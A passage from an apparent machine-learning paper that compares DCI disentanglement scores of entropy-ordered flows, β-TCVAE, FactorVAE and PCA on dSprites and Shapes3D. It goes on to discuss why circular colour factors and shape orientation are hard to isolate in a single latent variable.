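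| Model | DCI, dSprites | DCI, Shapes3D |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy-ordered flow, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Entropy-ordered flow, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| FactorVAE | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| PCA | 0.04 | 0.22 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the flow had the highest score of all the models on Shapes3D, but on dSprites it scored 0.07, barely better than PCA. The same objective, with the same weight, can therefore fail to separate even position, size and shape. These flows differ from the one trained on faces, so the low score doesn't show that the 121 stable face variables are meaningless.

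Part of the difficulty comes from the factors themselves. Each colour factor in Shapes3D forms a closed circle, and the flow used two variables for each, as the β-VAE in the first section did for rotation. On dSprites, the flow with $\lambda = 0.1$ needed two variables for the three shapes, and neither the flows nor the VAEs isolated orientation. In these cases, a single latent variable may have no recognizable role of its own, even if every training run finds it again.
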